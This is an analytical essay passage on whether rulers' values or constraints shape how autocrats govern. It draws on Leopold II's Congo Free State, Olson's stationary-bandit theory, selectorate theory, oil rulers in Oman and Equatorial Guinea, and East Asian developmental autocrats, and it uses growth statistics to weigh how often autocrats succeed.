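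When villages resisted, the companies could call in the Force Publique, Leopold's army of some 19,000 African soldiers under European officers. Soldiers had to produce a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they hadn't wasted it. Most of the hands came from corpses, but soldiers also mutilated living people. One soldier told a missionary, "They kill us if we don't bring the rubber."

Nobody knows how many people died. Bueno de Mesquita writes that Leopold's regime may have killed as many as ten million, but this figure is an estimate of the fall in population, and even that is in dispute. The first census, in 1924, counted about ten million people, and some historians believe that half the population had disappeared by then. Estimates of the starting population are little better than guesses. The explorer Henry Morton Stanley put it at 27 million, which Kivilu (1974) describes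 as a simple extrapolation from about 806,300 people.

Sanderson, in *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, instead worked backwards from the better data of the 1950s to 1885. He later concluded that the population had fallen by between one and five million, with the lower end more likely. A population can fall through fewer births as well as more deaths, and Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, attributes the decline mainly to infertility caused by disease. Sleeping sickness and other epidemics probably killed far more people than bullets did. But the rubber system made the epidemics worse, because soldiers spread infections and villagers with no time to farm went hungry.

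### Olson's stationary bandit

The Congo is a hard case for the best-known theory of why selfish rulers might govern tolerably well. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, took the idea from the story of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so people have no reason to produce more than they can hide. A "stationary bandit" robs the same people every year and does better if he leaves them a reason to work.

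Suppose a country produces 100 units when there is no tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by one unit because people work less. At a tax rate *t*, the ruler's revenue is 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is largest when *t* is one half.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
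| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bandit who arrives without warning can seize all 100 units, but only once. A ruler who taxes at 50 per cent gets 25 units every year, so he takes more in total if he stays for more than four years. He also gets half of anything his subjects add to their output, so he will spend one unit on a road whenever it raises output by more than two. Olson calls this selfish stake in the whole country's prosperity an encompassing interest. He argues that this interest also gives the ruler a reason to forbid the murder and maiming of his subjects, who pay the taxes.

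Voters have an even larger stake because they earn their living in the country as well as taxing it. In the example, a ruling majority that earned a third of the country's income would do best by setting a tax rate of 25 per cent, half the autocrat's rate.

Leopold held the Congo for 23 years, and his agents killed and maimed the people whose labour made him rich. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument assumes that settled rulers maximise profit, and cites Stalin and Mao as settled rulers who did not. Leopold is a more awkward example for Olson because he did want profit, and he made about 70 million francs from the system between 1896 and 1905.

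### Time, debt and wild rubber

Olson says that a ruler who doesn't expect to last will behave like a roving bandit, and Leopold's hold on the Congo was less secure than it looks in hindsight. In 1890 Belgium lent him money in return for an option to annex the territory ten years later. He also had reason to expect that plantations elsewhere would eventually bring down the price of rubber, as they did after 1910. But a short time horizon doesn't explain the companies' conduct as well. Abir had a 30-year concession and Anversoise a 50-year one, yet the wild rubber in their region was nearly exhausted in little more than a decade.

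Debt can have a similar effect, because a ruler who may go bankrupt this year can't wait for next year's harvest. This probably helps to explain why Leopold turned to forced labour in the early 1890s. But it can't explain why he kept it, because the quotas remained even after revenue from state lands had risen from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to more than 18 million in 1901.

The nature of rubber explains more. Collecting it took almost no investment or training, and boats could carry it out of the concessions by river, so Leopold could profit without a prosperous population and with hardly any roads or schools. Rulers who live on oil revenue need their subjects even less. Leopold could also invest the proceeds in Europe. If vines grow back by 2 per cent a year and money in Europe earns 4 per cent, an owner who cares only about income does better to strip the forest and invest the money.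 Olson's ruler looks after his country because he has to live off it, but Leopold also had Belgium to live off.

In the tax example, output falls because people choose to work less, but the sentries in the Congo took away that choice. Ten days of work out of fourteen amounts to a tax of about 70 per cent on a man's time, and exhaustion, rather than unwillingness to work, limited how much labour could be taken from him.

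Even so, Leopold needed living workers. On hearing about the severed hands, he reportedly called the practice idiotic because hands were "the one thing I need in the Congo". His interest in keeping workers alive protected few people because his agents and soldiers didn't share it. An agent earned his bonus on this year's rubber, and a soldier had to account for his bullets. Neither would lose anything if the district was empty in ten years. Leopold could have paid them differently, but that would have meant less rubber in the short term.

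### The size of the winning coalition

Bueno de Mesquita uses a different theory, which he and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). It starts from the ruler's winning coalition and the selectorate, the larger pool its members come from. In this theory, every ruler wants above all to keep power, and then to control as much money as possible.

Suppose a ruler can spend 100 units either on a public good worth one unit to every inhabitant or on favours for his supporters. If he has ten supporters, favours are worth ten units to each of them, so he buys their loyalty with favours. If he has 1,000, favours are worth only a tenth of a unit each, and he does better to provide the public good. The size of the selectorate, the pool from which he draws supporters, affects how much he has to pay them. If he needs ten supporters from a pool of 1,000, a supporter who defects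 has about one chance in a hundred of a place in the next ruler's coalition. The supporter will therefore stay loyal for far less than ten units, and the ruler can keep the rest.

On this account, Leopold supported good policies in Belgium because his governments needed many voters, and he looted the Congo because he needed only the men who ran it for him. The Congo fits this explanation well, since virtually the only goods he sent there were weapons for the Force Publique, and he built roads only where they helped to move rubber.

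Belgium fits the theory less well. Early in the reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million people could vote, so a majority of voters was little more than 1 per cent of the population. The theory predicts that governments would look after those voters, but the labour laws of 1873 and 1889 helped workers who mostly had no vote. Fear of unrest explains the laws better, though it is a different constraint from the one in the theory.

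### Would another owner have behaved differently?

Comparing Leopold's rule in Belgium and the Congo can't show that constraints decide how a ruler behaves and that his values hardly matter, because the same man ruled both under different constraints. To find out whether values matter, one would have to see how a different owner ruled the Congo under the same institutions.

Leopold's values may also have differed between the two places. Like a ruler who favours his home region, he may have cared somewhat about Belgians and hardly at all about Africans. His response to reports of abuses in the Congo suggests this. The American writer George Washington Williams described abuses there in an open letter to him in 1890. As the protests grew, Leopold appointed a commission of missionaries to protect the Congolese but made few serious reforms. He was by then rich enough to lower the quotas, and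 he had no rival who could have punished him for it.

Bueno de Mesquita tries to rule out racism by looking at Mobutu, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu also relied on a small coalition, stole on a vast scale and left his people poor, although he was Congolese. His case shows that a ruler can plunder the Congo without racial prejudice, but not that prejudice made no difference to Leopold. Bueno de Mesquita's own figures put Mobutu's victims in the hundreds of thousands rather than the millions.

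The theory allows a ruler's values to matter a good deal. A ruler with a small coalition has money left over after paying his supporters, and Bueno de Mesquita accepts that a civic-minded autocrat could spend it on good works, though he thinks such autocrats are rare. By this reasoning, Leopold's values should have mattered more in the Congo than in Belgium.

Other colonies provide the best evidence that a different owner might have done much the same. Lowes and Montero note that every major colonial power granted concessions to private companies, and in an earlier draft they call forced labour "nearly universal" in colonial Africa. France copied Leopold's system in the neighbouring French Congo, although the French government answered to a large electorate. Africans had no vote in France, so its large winning coalition did little for them. Bueno de Mesquita replies that atrocities elsewhere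 were not on the same scale, because governments in Europe restrained their colonists at least modestly.

Lowes and Montero also compare places that Leopold ruled at the same time. The borders of the two rubber concessions followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so villages just inside and just outside them had been similar before the concessions. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside the old borders had less education, less wealth and worse health than people just outside. Leopold ruled both sides, so his values can't explain this difference, though they may help explain why he granted the concessions.

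In 1908, after a long campaign by missionaries and journalists, Belgium annexed the Congo. The worst violence subsided and conditions improved markedly, but it is hard to say how much Leopold's removal contributed. The wild rubber was already running out, and Abir and Anversoise had left in 1906. Many of Leopold's officials kept their jobs. The new government taxed the Congolese partly to push them into working for European employers, made them grow cotton and other cash crops, and used forced labour, especially during the world wars. It also ran campaigns against sleeping sickness. De Boeck's *Les Héritiers de Léopold II* quotes the Belgian diplomat Pierre Orts, who returned from a visit worried that forced labour under Belgian rule resembled the excesses of the Free State.

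The Congolese had no more say in choosing their rulers after 1908 than before, but their government now had to answer to Belgian voters, some of whom had been shocked by the reports of severed hands. The improvement therefore depended partly on the values of the Belgian and foreign public rather than a ruler's.

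## Oil rulers in Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Even Leopold needed Congolese men to collect his rubber, but a ruler who lives on oil needs hardly any of his subjects' work. Foreign companies drill the wells with a small workforce and pay the government a share of the proceeds. He therefore has little of the selfish stake in his subjects' prosperity that Olson described, and what he does for them should depend more on his values. (He still needs soldiers and clerks, unlike a ruler who needs no human labour at all.)

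Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor before they exported oil, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Their records differ most in health and schooling, and least in political freedom.

### The rentier state

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something scarce rather than from producing anything. A rentier state is one whose government gets much of its income as rent from abroad. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy described such states in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in the 1980s.

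A government that depends on taxes has to bargain with taxpayers, who may demand a parliament in return. A government with oil can avoid this bargain. It can also buy support with jobs and contracts, and pay police to suppress any remaining opposition. The theory predicts lasting autocracy in Oman and Equatorial Guinea, and both have remained autocracies.

It predicts much less about health and schooling. A ruler can use oil money to win over the whole population, or only his generals and relatives. His choice may depend on how much he cares about his subjects and on the threats he faces.

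### Oman before and after 1970

Said bin Taimur became sultan in 1932. *'Without Sultan Qaboos, We Would Be Yemen'* (Phillips and Hunt, 2017) reports that Oman in 1970 had three primary schools with 900 boys, one hospital and ten kilometres of paved road. Said had forbidden his subjects to own cars or go to the cinema, according to Time, and people in the capital had to carry lanterns at night because he considered flashlights too blinding. Oil exports began in August 1967. Said's son Qaboos deposed him in July 1970.

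The health figures in the table come from *Addressing the Threat of Chronic Diseases in Oman* (2008).

| | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 181 | 86 | 35 | 11 |
| Life expectancy, in years | 49.3 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 74.3 |

Child mortality has changed little since then, and UNICEF's *Oman* puts it at 10.3 per 1,000 in 2024. By 2014 the country had 1,048 schools and 523,522 pupils, according to AlMawali, AlHarthi and AlRasbi.

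In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme ranked 135 countries by their progress in health, education and income since 1970, and Oman came first, ahead of China. Four other Arab countries were also in the top ten, according to Reinl's *Arab states among leaders in raising living standards*, and two of them, Tunisia and Morocco, have little oil. Life expectancy across the Arab states rose by 18 years between 1970 and 2010, according to the UN Information Service. In Oman it had risen by about 27 years by 2008, according to figures in the business magazine MEED. An ordinary Arab government might therefore have achieved about two-thirds of Oman's gain.

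### Said's fear of debt

Said inherited a state deep in debt. According to Qatar Digital Library's *The Financial Troubles of Said bin Taimur*, he refused to approve any project until he had all the money for it. In a 1968 public statement, reprinted in *Justification* on the 55 FST RAMC veterans' page, he argued that borrowing at interest was usury and that his religion forbade it.

His caution explains much of the neglect before 1967. He then had only three years of oil income, at first at less than $1.50 a barrel, and he began to spend it. Phillips and Hunt note that by the end of 1969 he had completed a water supply for the capital and builders were working on two hospitals and a girls' school. Qaboos later exaggerated how little his father had left him, telling Omanis in 1980 that they had had no hospitals ten years earlier. Aramco World (1986), an oil company's magazine, reported that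 Oman had 12 hospital beds in 1970, but the new government's own figure was 276, including military and private beds.

A shortage of money can't explain why Oman had only 900 pupils under Said. *Economic Development*, published by Oman's Ministry of Information and Tourism, shows that the country had budget surpluses between 1967 and 1970 and built up savings abroad. In the first school year after the coup, it had 16 schools and 6,941 pupils. Two years later it had 68 schools and 24,481 pupils, although government revenue had grown by only 17 per cent between 1970 and 1972. Oil prices did not rise sharply until the end of 1973. The new government put many classes in rented or temporary buildings and hired teachers from abroad, which Said could also have done.

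### The Dhofar war and British advisers

Said allowed few schools, at least partly because he thought they were dangerous. He once predicted that an educated young Omani would finish his studies in Moscow and "come back here to foment trouble". In 1966 the British consul-general reported that Said knew the value of education but couldn't see how to get it without creating a force for disruption. So he may have cared about his subjects as much as many autocrats do, but feared them more.

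Qaboos had the opposite incentive, because rebels in the southern province of Dhofar had been fighting Sultan Said since 1965. Marxists backed by neighbouring South Yemen had taken over the movement, and British officials believed in 1970 that the rebels were close to victory. Qaboos paid rebels to hand in their weapons and built roads, schools and hospitals in the province. His government also gave young Dhofaris motorcycles to keep them away from the guerrillas, according to the United Nations University. Even an indifferent ruler would spend to end a revolt, so this spending is weak evidence that Qaboos was benevolent. But Said had faced the same rebels for five years without opening schools, so Qaboos either cared more about his subjects or had a better idea of how to stop a rebellion.

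Qaboos's conduct after the war is better evidence of his values. The rebellion had largely collapsed by the end of 1975, and an indifferent ruler could then have cut spending, but the number of schools grew from 176 in 1975 to 257 in 1977, and child mortality fell by about two-thirds in the decade after 1975. Qaboos still had a selfish reason to keep spending because, as Phillips and Hunt argue, much of his authority rested on a story in which he alone had rescued Omanis from poverty. That incentive was weaker than a civil war, though, and many autocrats have praised themselves in propaganda without providing services such as childhood vaccination. Part of the spending seems most likely to have come from real concern for Omanis.

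Qaboos's influence is hard to separate from Britain's. British soldiers and intelligence officers carried out the coup almost entirely by themselves. One official had called Qaboos "a much better bet" than his father, especially because he might rely on British support and advice. Britain had also helped to shape him. *The Making of a Client* (Power 2026) examines its part in his education from the mid-1950s. British officials therefore chose Oman's reforming sultan and stayed to advise him. But British advice alone had achieved little under his father, Said. All but one of Said's ministers were British, and the consul-general had suggested that he cut customs duties and divide up the oil revenue, according to a file in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Political development*.

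Qaboos was also lucky in the staff available to him, without whom a well-meaning sultan would have achieved less. A revolution in Zanzibar in 1964 had driven out much of the island's Arab population, many of them of Omani descent and educated in British schools. Qaboos invited Omanis abroad to come home, and by 1975 between 8,000 and 10,000 people from Zanzibar had moved to Oman. They ran much of the new civil service, as well as banks and ports.

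Whatever Qaboos's motives were, replacing Said probably saved many children. If Said had stayed another five years and the whole decline in child mortality had come five years later, the rate in 1980 would have been 149 per 1,000 instead of 86, or about 63 more deaths per 1,000 children. This estimate may be too high, because Said was already building hospitals.

However, another successor might have saved as many. The obvious alternative was Qaboos's uncle Tariq, who became prime minister after the coup and wanted an outward-looking country with a constitutional monarchy. Qaboos rejected the constitution. MEED reports that his government arrested up to 200 alleged opposition activists in 1994. Forty years after the coup, he was still prime minister, defence minister and finance minister. His personal preferences may have affected Omanis' political freedom more than their schools and clinics.

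### Macías and Obiang in Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea, a small former Spanish colony in central Africa, became independent in 1968 under Francisco Macías Nguema. He made himself president for life and had politicians, officials and teachers killed. Estimates of the death toll run to tens of thousands in a country of about 300,000 people, and perhaps a third of the population fled.

Macías had no oil, and his government depended on cocoa. Production collapsed as the people who grew it fled. Even a wholly selfish ruler would have protected them if he had thought clearly. An incentive to treat subjects well does little for them if the ruler is too frightened or deluded to act on it.

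In 1979 Teodoro Obiang Nguema Mbasogo, Macías's nephew and a senior officer in his regime, overthrew him and had him shot. The mass killing ended, but torture and arbitrary arrests continued. Obiang had served Macías through the terror, so the two may have differed less in kindness than in how much violence they thought they needed.

Companies found oil in Equatorial Guinea in the 1990s. Income was $330 a head before then, according to Polity's *How Health and Education Pay the Price for Self-Dealing in Equatorial Guinea*, and the country later became the richest per head in sub-Saharan Africa. Human Rights Watch (2009) calculated that the economy had grown by more than 5,000 per cent since the discovery. Income has since fallen to roughly $7,000 a head as the oil runs out.

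Health and schooling improved far less than this wealth allowed. Recent UN estimates put deaths before age five at roughly 70 per 1,000 births, about seven times the rate in Oman. Around two in five children of primary-school age were out of school in 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Equatorial Guinea* (2017) found that the government spent only 2 to 3 per cent of its budget on health and education in 2008 and 2011, and about 80 per cent on infrastructure. Much of what it built was of little use to ordinary people. Obiang chose to put a new capital, Oyala, in the middle of the jungle. Human Rights Watch's *Manna From Heaven* (2017) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that Oyala would take half of the national budget in 2016.

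The ruling family prospered. In 2017 a Paris court convicted Obiang's eldest son, Teodorín, then vice-president, of embezzling public money and ordered the confiscation of his French property, including a mansion on one of the most expensive streets in Paris. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2021. An article reposted in GlobalGayz's *Equatorial Guinea News & Reports* also alleges that the American and South African homes and cars he bought from 2004 to 2006 cost more than the state's education spending for 2005.

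### Why Obiang did less than Qaboos

Equatorial Guinea had even fewer people than Oman, which should have made good services easier to pay for. Obiang also had enough money and time, since he had already ruled for more than ten years when the oil was found and then had decades of revenue. Hospitals and schools were harder to run because Macías had killed or driven out many of the country's educated people. Qaboos also began with very few trained people, but he hired foreigners and invited emigrants home.

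The threats the two men faced explain more. Dhofari rebels drew support from poor people, so a sultan could weaken them by building clinics. Obiang's enemies were more often men who wanted the oil money for themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Well Oiled* counts three alleged coup attempts in 2004, one of which involved South African mercenaries. Clinics would not stop mercenaries, so Obiang had more reason to pay guards and relatives. He also had no patron as closely involved in his government as Britain was in Qaboos's.

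These incentives explain why Obiang could spend so little on his people, but not why he chose to. Basic vaccination and primary schools are cheap for a country with so much oil, and providing them would have posed little danger to him. His record therefore suggests that he cared very little about his subjects' welfare, though not that he wanted to hurt them.

### Migrant workers in the Gulf

Oman's record looks less benevolent if we count everyone who lives under its ruler. Slavery was legal until Qaboos abolished it in 1970. But the country then came to depend on labourers, maids and nurses from South Asia and elsewhere. Foreigners now make up about four in ten of its residents, compared with nearly nine in ten in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

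Under the *kafala*, or sponsorship, system, a foreign worker's right to live in a Gulf monarchy depends on an employer. For decades workers generally needed that employer's permission to change jobs, and in some countries to go home. Many employers kept their workers' passports or paid them late, knowing that a worker who complained might be deported. Several Gulf governments, including Oman's, have loosened the rules since 2020. Most migrants earn more than they could at home, but some arrive so deep in debt to recruiters that they can't afford to leave a bad employer.

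Qaboos treated the Omanis from Zanzibar very differently. Some came from families that had lived on the island for 200 years, yet they got citizenship immediately. One of them told Phillips and Hunt that this was "worth diamonds". A Bangladeshi builder who had worked in Muscat for half his life would normally not get citizenship at all. Like the rulers who favoured their home regions, Qaboos seems to have cared more about people he regarded as his own.

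Oil wealth also gives citizens a reason to keep this distinction. If a million citizens share $10 billion a year equally, each gets $10,000, but if 700,000 foreign residents become citizens, each share falls to about $5,900. In Qatar, sharing the oil and gas income equally among all residents would cut each citizen's share by nearly nine-tenths. A ruler who wanted to treat everyone equally would therefore face opposition from citizens, whose support he needs.

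## Developmental autocrats in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore

Qaboos could pay for schools with oil money, but South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had almost no natural resources to sell. Yet under four autocrats, their economies grew at some of the fastest rates in history. Admirers of strong rule, including Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, have held up Singapore in particular as a model. All four rulers were developmental autocrats, meaning autocrats under whom the income and health of most subjects rise quickly over a long period. The term describes only results. These rulers may have wanted their subjects to prosper, needed them to, or merely held office while they did.

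### Exports, land reform and housing

Park Chung-hee, an army general, seized power in South Korea in 1961. He took control of the banks and made them lend cheaply to exporters. His officials set export targets, and he chaired monthly meetings to check progress. Lane (2025) notes in *Manufacturing Revolutions* that the country had at least 38 kinds of export incentive before 1973 and offered them on much the same terms to every industry.

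Chiang Kai-shek, who had led China's Nationalist government since 1928, lost the civil war to Mao's Communists and retreated to Taiwan in 1949. His government there capped farm rents at 37.5 per cent of the main crop. In 1953 it made landlords sell it most of the land they rented out, then resold that land to the tenants. His son Chiang Ching-kuo, who was president from 1978 to 1988, built ports, motorways and a steelworks and backed the electronics industry.

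Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. He courted foreign manufacturers, and his government bought land cheaply by compulsory purchase and built flats on it. The share of Singaporeans living in public housing rose from less than 10% when he took office to nearly 90% when he stepped down. He also prosecuted corrupt officials and paid senior civil servants well so they had less reason to take bribes.

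The growth figures in the table come from Easterly and Pennings, who also estimated how much of the growth each ruler was responsible for. The life expectancies are approximate.

| Ruler | Years counted | Yearly growth in income per head | Ruler's estimated contribution, in points (95% range) | Life expectancy at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park Chung-hee | 19 | 6.4% | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.1) | 55 to 65 |
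| Chiang Kai-shek (from 1952) | 23 | 5.5% | 1.3 (0.1 to 2.5) | 59 to 71 |
| Chiang Ching-kuo | 10 | 6.8% | 1.9 (0.5 to 3.4) | 72 to 73 |
| Lee Kuan Yew | 30 | 6.3% | 2.1 (0.7 to 3.5) | 66 to 75 |

At these rates, income per head more than tripled under Park and under the elder Chiang, doubled under his son and rose about six and a half times under Lee. All four are among the few rulers whose effect on growth is distinguishable from zero, but they probably did not cause most of the growth. The rest of Asia was growing fast too. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power in South Korea after Park, has a higher estimated effect than any of them, at 2.35 points, although he dismantled much of Park's economic policy. He may have benefited from factories that Park had built, and the method would wrongly attribute that benefit to him.

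The share of young people in secondary school also rose, from roughly a third to three-quarters in South Korea between 1965 and 1980, and from under half to about 70 per cent in Singapore between 1970 and 1990. Taiwan extended free schooling from six years to nine in 1968. Life expectancy was rising quickly in many poor countries at the time, including Mao's China after the famine, so these rulers probably deserve only part of the credit for their subjects' longer lives.

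### Repression

Park held presidential elections in the 1960s and again in 1971, when he won narrowly. In October 1972 he declared martial law, dissolved the National Assembly and introduced the Yushin ("revitalising") constitution, which let him serve any number of six-year terms and name a third of the assembly. From 1974 Koreans could go to prison for criticising it. His intelligence service tortured suspects, and in 1975 the government hanged eight men less than a day after the Supreme Court confirmed their sentences. A Korean court cleared them in 2007. Park also restricted strikes, and factory hours were among the longest in the world. In 1970 a young garment worker, Jeon Tae-il, burned himself to death in Seoul to protest against working conditions.

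In Taiwan the worst violence came before Chiang moved there. In 1947 his troops put down an uprising against Nationalist rule, and a government commission later estimated that they killed between 18,000 and 28,000 people. Martial law lasted from 1949 to 1987. In this period, known as the White Terror, military courts imprisoned tens of thousands of people as suspected communists or supporters of independence, and the authorities executed several thousand. Chiang Ching-kuo ran the secret police during the harshest years.

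Lee's government killed far fewer people, but it could hold opponents indefinitely without trial. In one night in February 1963 the police arrested more than a hundred left-wing politicians, trade unionists and students. Chia Thye Poh, an opposition member of parliament arrested in 1966, spent 23 years in detention without charge. Singapore continued to hold elections, but Lee's party won every seat in parliament from 1968 until it lost a by-election in 1981.

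Communists did threaten all three states, but the governments also used that threat to justify repressing people who were not communists. Some of the repression may have helped growth by keeping wages down or silencing landlords, but it is hard to see how hanging eight men or locking up Chia for two decades could have helped.

### Park's heavy-industry drive

Lane directly tested whether one of Park's own decisions worked, which growth figures can't show. In January 1973 Park announced a drive to build up six industries: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Foreign lenders had been doubtful. In 1969 the World Bank helped to block a Korean steel mill, arguing that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. Park's government lent to the six industries at low interest, let them import equipment almost free of duty and cut their taxes. Subsidised loans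 of all kinds made up half of domestic credit in this period, at interest rates about five percentage points below normal.

Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before and after the announcement. The studies of night lights used the same approach to compare a leader's birth region with the rest of the country. The comparison is fair only if the two groups of industries would have grown at similar rates without the targeting, and they did grow at similar rates between 1967 and 1972, before the announcement.

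In Lane's most detailed data, the drive raised output in the targeted industries to about 2.3 times, on average, what it would otherwise have been. In less detailed data that start earlier, the figure is about 1.8. Output per worker was more than 15 per cent higher. The gap in output remained after the drive ended in 1979, and Korea's strength in exporting these goods became fully apparent only in the 1980s. Industries that bought the steel and machinery also grew faster, while those that supplied the targeted industries gained little.

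Park might have chosen industries that were about to grow quickly everywhere, so Lane also compared them with the same industries in other countries. Korean heavy-industry exports rose relative to those industries too. The evidence on efficiency is weaker. Between 1980 and 1986, plants in the targeted industries were only 0 to 6 per cent more productive than others after allowing for the capital and labour they used.

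This is good evidence that Park's policy built heavy industry, but not that it made Koreans better off. Savers, taxpayers or other borrowers bore the cost of the cheap loans. Lane found no sign that the drive reduced investment in other industries, but he didn't add up its costs or estimate its effect on the whole economy.

Park's reasons for the heavy-industry drive were mainly military. In 1969 President Nixon told America's Asian allies to provide for their own defence, and South Korea, which had no arms industry, faced a better-armed North. Lane's *Online Appendix for Manufacturing Revolutions* found that *New York Times* coverage of a possible troop withdrawal from Korea first peaked around 1970. Planners chose steel and machinery largely because weapons require them. The drive also depended on Park personally. He launched it a few months after seizing unlimited power, and the government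 withdrew it after his intelligence chief killed him in 1979. Park's decisions therefore had a large effect on what Korea produced, but they are better evidence of his fear of invasion than of his concern for ordinary Koreans.

### Aims, threats, aid and inheritance

None of the four rulers looted their countries on anything like Mobutu's scale, which suggests they wanted something other than money. A ruler who cares about his subjects might behave this way, but so might one who wants a powerful nation or a place in history and gives very little weight to the welfare of any particular worker. Park's treatment of factory workers fits the second description better.

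The political scientists Doner, Ritchie and Slater put more weight on the threats rulers faced. A ruler who fears invasion needs a strong army, and he also needs a population that will not revolt while he pays for it. If he has oil, he can use the revenue to fund the army and keep the population content. Without such revenue, he has to make the economy more productive, which requires competent officials and educated workers. They call this combination of foreign threat, popular unrest and scarce resources "systemic vulnerability". They argue that South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore all experienced it, while Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand did not, so their rulers could stay in power with weaker states. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, concludes from their article that elites can face constraints outside democracies too.

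This explanation fits the contrast with the oil rulers well. Obiang could neglect his subjects because foreign companies supplied his revenue, but Park needed Korean workers to earn the money for his army. On this view, even an indifferent ruler in Park's position would have built schools. However, the comparison covers only seven countries, and other threatened rulers did badly. South Vietnam was in greater danger than South Korea and collapsed. North Korea has prepared for war since the 1950s, and hundreds of thousands of its people starved in the 1990s. A threatened ruler has a strong reason to develop his country, but he also has to know how and be willing to change course when his methods fail.

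American aid also helped, but it did not make success likely. The United States gave Taiwan roughly $100 million a year in economic aid from the early 1950s to 1965, protected the island with its navy and pressed its government to make room for private business. South Korea received enormous sums in the 1950s under its first president, Syngman Rhee, but grew slowly, and its boom began in the 1960s as the aid was falling. Mobutu received American support for decades and ruined his country.

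The rulers also inherited advantages. Japan had ruled Taiwan and Korea as colonies and left railways, land surveys and primary schools. By the time Park took power, the American occupation and Rhee had carried out land reform in Korea, and most Korean children were in primary school. Singapore was a busy port with British courts and an established civil service, and was already one of the richest places in Asia. Hong Kong, which had a similar inheritance, grew about as fast in these decades under governors sent from London who did much less economic planning. Singapore might therefore have done nearly as well under a less famous leader, though Hong Kong's governors were not elected either.

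### Chiang in China and in Taiwan

Like Leopold II, Chiang ruled two very different places. On the mainland, his officials were notoriously corrupt, and his government printed so much money that it had to replace the currency in 1948. The new currency became almost worthless within a year, and his armies then lost the country. In Taiwan, prices were stable and incomes grew under his rule. Easterly and Pennings's growth data for Taiwan start in 1952, so their favourable estimate for Chiang leaves out his whole record on the mainland.

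In 1930 Chiang's government passed a law that limited farm rents in China to 37.5 per cent of the main crop, the same limit it enforced in Taiwan two decades later. The law mostly went unenforced on the mainland because landlords dominated local government and Chiang needed their support. In Taiwan the landlords were local people with no influence over the Nationalists, and after the killings of 1947 few of them dared to object. Nationalist officials from the mainland owned almost no land on the island, so they lost nothing from the reform. These differences can explain why the limit took effect in Taiwan without assuming that Chiang had become more sympathetic to tenants.

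Chiang may still have learned from his defeat. He blamed it partly on corruption and on the Communists' appeal to peasants, and he purged his party after reaching Taiwan. His circumstances had also improved. On the mainland he had fought Japan for eight years and then the Communists, in a country of about 500 million people. Taiwan had fewer than ten million, and the American navy protected it from Mao's forces.

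Chiang's record is strong evidence against judging a ruler's character by his country's growth. By that measure, he would have seemed incompetent or indifferent to his subjects in 1949, but competent and concerned for them in 1975. His record is weaker evidence that the ruler made no difference, because nobody knows what a different ruler would have done with Taiwan.

### How often autocrats raise growth

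People remember Park and Lee because their countries grew so fast. The economist William Easterly has argued that people confuse the share of growth miracles that happened under autocrats, which may be over half, with the share of autocrats who produce miracles. Someone deciding whether to accept an autocrat needs to know the second share.

The two shares can differ enormously because growth varies more among autocracies. Combining Easterly and Pennings's figures for leaders, countries and yearly noise, in that order, gives the standard deviation of a leader's ten-year average, over which the noise partly cancels out:

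autocracies: √(1.35² + 0.72² + 4.99²/10) ≈ 2.2 points

democracies: √(1.04² + 0.42² + 2.62²/10) ≈ 1.4 points

If autocracies and democracies were equally common and grew equally fast on average, and their average growth rates over a decade followed a bell curve, about 3.4 per cent of autocrats' decades would be miracles, with yearly growth at least four points above normal. The figure for democrats would be 0.2 per cent. Autocrats would account for about 94 per cent of all miracles, but a country that accepted an autocrat would have only about one chance in thirty of a miracle, and the same chance of a disaster, with growth at least four points below normal. Differences in leaders' quality would explain only about a quarter of the extra variance among autocracies, and noise would explain more than 60 per cent.

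The real odds seem to be worse than in this example. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) covers 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 and counts every ruler of a country that fell short of full democracy as an autocrat. Income per head grew by an average of 1.1 per cent a year under autocrats and 2.0 per cent under democrats. When all the leaders were ranked by growth, 27 per cent of autocrats and 14 per cent of democrats were in the bottom fifth, while 18 per cent of autocrats and 21 per cent of democrats were in the top fifth. Autocracies are often poor or at war for reasons that predate the ruler, so these differences don't show how much harm the autocrats did.

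Rizio and Skali then counted the autocrats whose growth records looked too good or too bad to be luck. Even if no autocrat had any effect on growth, chance alone would put about 2.5 per cent in each group. They found 3.3 per cent in the good group, which is not distinguishable from chance, and 6.8 per cent in the bad group.

Good autocrats may still exist, because the test can miss them. If yearly noise in growth is five points, a ruler who adds two points of growth a year for ten years will pass the test only about a quarter of the time. But the test is equally likely to miss a bad autocrat whose effect is just as large, and it still found twice as many bad autocrats as good ones.

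Rizio and Skali also compared growth before and after these rulers took power. Under the apparently good autocrats, growth in the first five or ten years was not significantly higher than before, so many of them may have taken over countries that were already doing well. This result is telling because these rulers had been selected for high growth, which should have made an improvement easier to find. The fall in growth under the bad autocrats is less convincing, because rulers selected for low growth would tend to show a fall even if they had only been unlucky. Park is a better example for admirers of autocracy than Chiang Ching-kuo because Chiang inherited a boom and Park did not.

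### The defenders' replies

A country would struggle to pick an autocrat with Lee's intelligence and aims, as a defender of autocracy might propose. Easterly and Pennings could identify very few good leaders even in hindsight, and a country has to choose a ruler before there is any record to judge. An autocrat is also hard to remove if the choice turns out to be wrong.

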